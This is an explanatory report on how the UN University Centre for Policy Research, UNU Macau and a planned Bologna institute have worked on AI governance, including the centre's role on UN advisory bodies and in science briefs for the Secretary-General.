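The New York team started working on digital subjects in 2013, a year before UNU founded the centre in Tokyo. It did research for the UN's 2014 human rights report on privacy, and in 2017 it wrote a paper for the UN's Chief Executives Board on cyber norms, the standards of conduct that governments expect of one another online. According to UNU-CPR, staff then helped draft and edit the Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies and a high-level UN panel's report on digital cooperation.

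AI became a separate subject in 2018. UNU appointed a research fellow on emerging cybertechnologies, who was the lead organiser of a conference on governing AI that June at the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank. The conference took place a month before the merger, which suggests that the AI work came from the New York side of the merged centre.

The centre also set up the AI and Global Governance Platform, a website where outside experts wrote short pieces on subjects from nuclear weapons to African development. UNU-CPR said its mandate for the platform came from the Strategy on New Technologies, but the centre's staff had helped draft that strategy, so the mandate is weaker evidence of outside demand than it appears.

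UNU had large ambitions for this work. Hillary McBride, then its head of communications, told Rogers in December 2018 that AI was developing faster than people could safely govern it, and that only the UN had the convening power to build a governance structure. Her first claim has held up, but the second was too strong. By late 2023 the G7, the European Union and the African Union all had their own AI initiatives, and the UN was looking for ways to connect them.

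### Converging risks

In May 2019 the centre published *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, on how the UN could understand and anticipate the dangers of AI combined with cyber technology and biotechnology. Technologies converge, in this sense, when progress in one makes another more powerful. For example, software that finds flaws in computer code can make hacking easier, and software that analyses genetic data might help someone design a pathogen. An organisation that handles weapons, health and computer crime in separate departments could easily miss a danger that involves all three.

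The centre's strategy from the same year explains why it expected diplomacy to struggle with this. Digital tools are intrusive, widely available and usable for good or harm. States do not control them, but the UN works mainly through dealings between states. The centre therefore wanted to help UN officials see the risks earlier and to build a network of companies and researchers they could consult. It worked with Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, and with universities including Tsinghua and Harvard.

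The diagnosis was sensible, though better foresight does not give the UN power over the companies that develop the technology. The centre still works on much the same subjects. It now drafts papers for UN leaders on AI and biological risks, but they usually cover one technology at a time.

### From programme to pillar

In 2019 the centre had a programme called Digital Technology and Global Order. Besides the platform, it included research on how cyber capabilities affect sovereignty and strategy. A third project, Code 8.7, recruited computer scientists to the centre's work on modern slavery, with partners including the Alan Turing Institute in London. The centre had also used AI as a research tool, applying machine learning to measure how much aid governments spent on fighting slavery between 2000 and 2013.

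The centre ended the separate programme when it regrouped its work. It moved AI into the Anticipatory Action and Innovation pillar, which it started in 2023, according to the United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*. The pillar's head, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, is a data scientist who had modelled COVID-19 in humanitarian crises for the UN and founded a research lab on accountable AI at the University of Ottawa.

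The old programme was about power and security between states, whereas UNU-CPR's priorities for 2022 to 2026 put more weight on helping the UN use AI, for instance to forecast humanitarian crises, and on how such analysis affects women, children and forced migrants. In 2024 the centre studied the role of AI in peace and conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. It also worked with UNU's electronic governance unit and the UN Economic Commission for Africa to take African experts and officials through an early draft of the Global Digital Compact.

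AI is only part of the pillar's work, and possibly not the largest part. Neither of the pillar's two performance measures in the United Nations University's 2026-2027 budget mentions AI. UNU also classifies the pillar under social change and economic development, although its strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 includes a theme for transformative technologies.

### Was the centre's role on the AI advisory body "central"?

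In April 2023, the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, whose secretariat the centre ran, called for a timetable for international arrangements on AI. That August, the Secretary-General announced a second group with a similar name, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The Body had 39 members from 33 countries and a 12-month term from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

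In preparation, the centre published *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* nine days before the term began. This technical note by Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) brought together the main questions about governing AI globally. Fournier-Tombs then became the Body's research lead, to coordinate research support for its members.

In the UNU Council's report on 2024, the United Nations University (2025) credits the centre with a "central role" in the Body, through research and policy advice. But the project document from the Digital Cooperation Fund, the UN trust fund that helped to pay for the work, names the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology as lead agency and host of the secretariat (*Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Communications about the Body's work also needed that office's approval unless the partners agreed otherwise.

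UNU was one of three participating organisations but was allotted nothing in the first round, in November 2023. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) was allotted up to $264,263 to bring members to a meeting in New York, and the envoy's office up to $63,317 for help with researching and drafting the interim report. The signature page for organisations with commitments to deliver at that stage listed only these two.

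UNU may still have contributed substantially, since it could have paid Fournier-Tombs from its own funds and later allotments may have been different. The project document also made UNU and the envoy's office jointly responsible for one of the harder problems, reducing the risk that members would not agree in time. They were supposed to do this by providing impartial analysis of the contentious issues. "Central" therefore seems fair for the research, but too strong for the Body as a whole. Here, unlike on the multilateralism board, the centre supplied expertise to a process that another office controlled.

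### The new UN panel and dialogue

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its proposals included an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

Governments took up the first two. In the Global Digital Compact, they agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings, according to slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted terms for the dialogue and a panel of 40 experts, as reported in Global Radar's blog post *New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025).

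The centre's known contribution to the panel is outside advice. In an article for the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory, Fournier-Tombs proposed four ways for the panel to approach risk. The panel must assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities every year, and the United Nations University's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes the panel's method of evaluating risk as crucial to its success.

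The centre may have done more behind the scenes. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the panel and the dialogue, and lists UNU as a participating organisation. But the fund also supports other digital projects, so the listing does not show that UNU, or the centre in particular, worked on either one.

### Briefs for the Secretary-General

The centre has a stronger claim to influence over what the Scientific Advisory Board publishes, because UNU's budget describes the centre as the board's "secretariat and research lead". Guterres set up the board in August 2023 to give UN leaders quick advice on science. It has 15 scientists, eight from outside the UN and seven from within it.

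The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* for 2025 supports the second half of that description. UNU and the Secretary-General's office drew up a list of topics with the board and its partner institutions. UNU then synthesised the evidence and drafted the briefs, which also drew on roundtables with specialists. The Secretary-General's office reviewed the drafts for risks, arranged peer review through the partner institutions and distributed the approved versions.

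The term "secretariat" is less exact, because the Secretary-General's office leads the programme, convenes the UN's chief scientists and presents findings to senior managers. UNU at most shares the secretariat's work. The Secretary-General's office also reviews the briefs before they are published, which limits the centre's independence here. The UNU Charter protects what researchers publish in their own names, but these briefs belong to the board.

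The programme counted nine finished briefs by the end of 2025, against a target of six. It lists seven as work from that year, so the total probably includes earlier briefs on synthetic biology and neurotechnology. One of the seven is on verifying frontier AI, the most capable models. Governments will be reluctant to agree to international limits on AI if they cannot verify that others are keeping to them. The board also started a brief on AI deception in 2025. Both subjects are closer to technical AI safety research than most of the centre's earlier work.

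### UNU Macau

UNU Macau began in the early 1990s as the UNU International Institute for Software Technology, some two decades before UNU created the centre. By 2018 it had become the Institute on Computing and Society, and Rogers found its researchers gathering evidence on whether women had equal access to digital technology. It later took its present name, the UNU Institute in Macau. The name changes roughly follow its work, which moved from software to the social effects of computing and then to digital technology for development.

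The institute also has its own management. Its director reports to the Rector, manages its budget and hires its staff, according to the United Nations University's job advertisement, *Director, UNU-MACAU (D1)*. The centre's director has no authority over the institute. The institute's income includes endowment returns, institutional contributions and project funding. Macau's government gave UNU $265,165 in 2025, and the institute advises that government on diversifying the local economy.

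In 2024 the institute held the "AI for All" conference, where participants developed policy guidelines on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). At the conference it also launched the UNU Global AI Network, whose members now help it train policymakers and diplomats. In 2025, according to the United Nations University, another AI conference, an education day and a youth competition attracted hundreds of participants from more than 20 countries.

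The institute's largest current project is an economic simulator for the Arab region, which it is developing with the UN's commission for Western Asia using language models and agent-based modelling. The project has a budget of $176,000 and is due to end in March 2028. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, each following their own rules, so that researchers can see what happens when a policy changes. A government could use such a model to compare versions of a welfare scheme before introducing one, though the results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulated people behave like real ones.

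The institute has also done research for the Asian Development Bank on open-source AI as a public good, and it works with UN Women on protecting women from online threats.

| | Centre for Policy Research | UNU Macau |
|---|---|---|
| Location | New York and Geneva, close to diplomats and UN offices | Macau, close to mainland China and Hong Kong |
| Main audience | UN leaders and member states | Policymakers, students, teachers and technologists, especially from the Global South |
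| Typical work on AI | Policy papers, science briefs, support for advisory bodies | Simulation tools, applied research, training, conferences |
| Teaching | No formal teaching | Short courses, with degree programmes planned at partner universities |
| Programme budget, 2026-2027 | $222,000 for the pillar that includes AI | $473,000 for six programmes, not all on AI |

The centre and UNU Macau differ most clearly in what they produce. The centre's AI work usually results in a document for someone who takes part in UN decisions, while UNU Macau is more likely to produce a tool or a course. The two seem to work mostly separately, and neither names the other as a collaborator in its plans for 2026-2027.

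Their subjects are starting to overlap, though. Global AI governance has been the centre's speciality within UNU since 2018. In December 2025 UNU Macau was about to open a hub on the same subject with Tsinghua University, and was considering a joint master's degree in it.

### The institute planned for Bologna

The overlap will grow when UNU opens its Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Bologna, with support from the Italian government. In August 2025 Global Radar expected the institute to be fully operational by the end of that year. In October UNU confirmed that the institute would open in 2026 instead, but in December the university was still negotiating the agreements with Italy. The institute does not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

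Descriptions of the institute's purpose also differ. Global Radar reported that the institute's mission was to use big data and AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, with an emphasis on training in the Global South, which is close to UNU Macau's work. In UNU's annual report for 2025, the Rector instead called the institute a "dedicated research engine for responsible AI governance", which is closer to the centre's work.

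Bologna will have far more money for AI than the centre does. Italy's pledged capital alone would yield about $1.8 million a year at UNU's current withdrawal rate, while the centre's pillar has about $111,000 a year in project money for all its topics, including AI.

General research on AI governance therefore seems likely to move to Bologna over time. The centre would find it easier to keep the work that depends on being in New York and Geneva, such as drafting briefs with the Secretary-General's office and following negotiations between governments. UNU Macau has its partners in Asia and its training programmes, but it could compete with Bologna for the same donors. UNU left the new institute out of its 2026-2027 budget until it completes the agreements, so the budget does not settle how the three will divide the subject.
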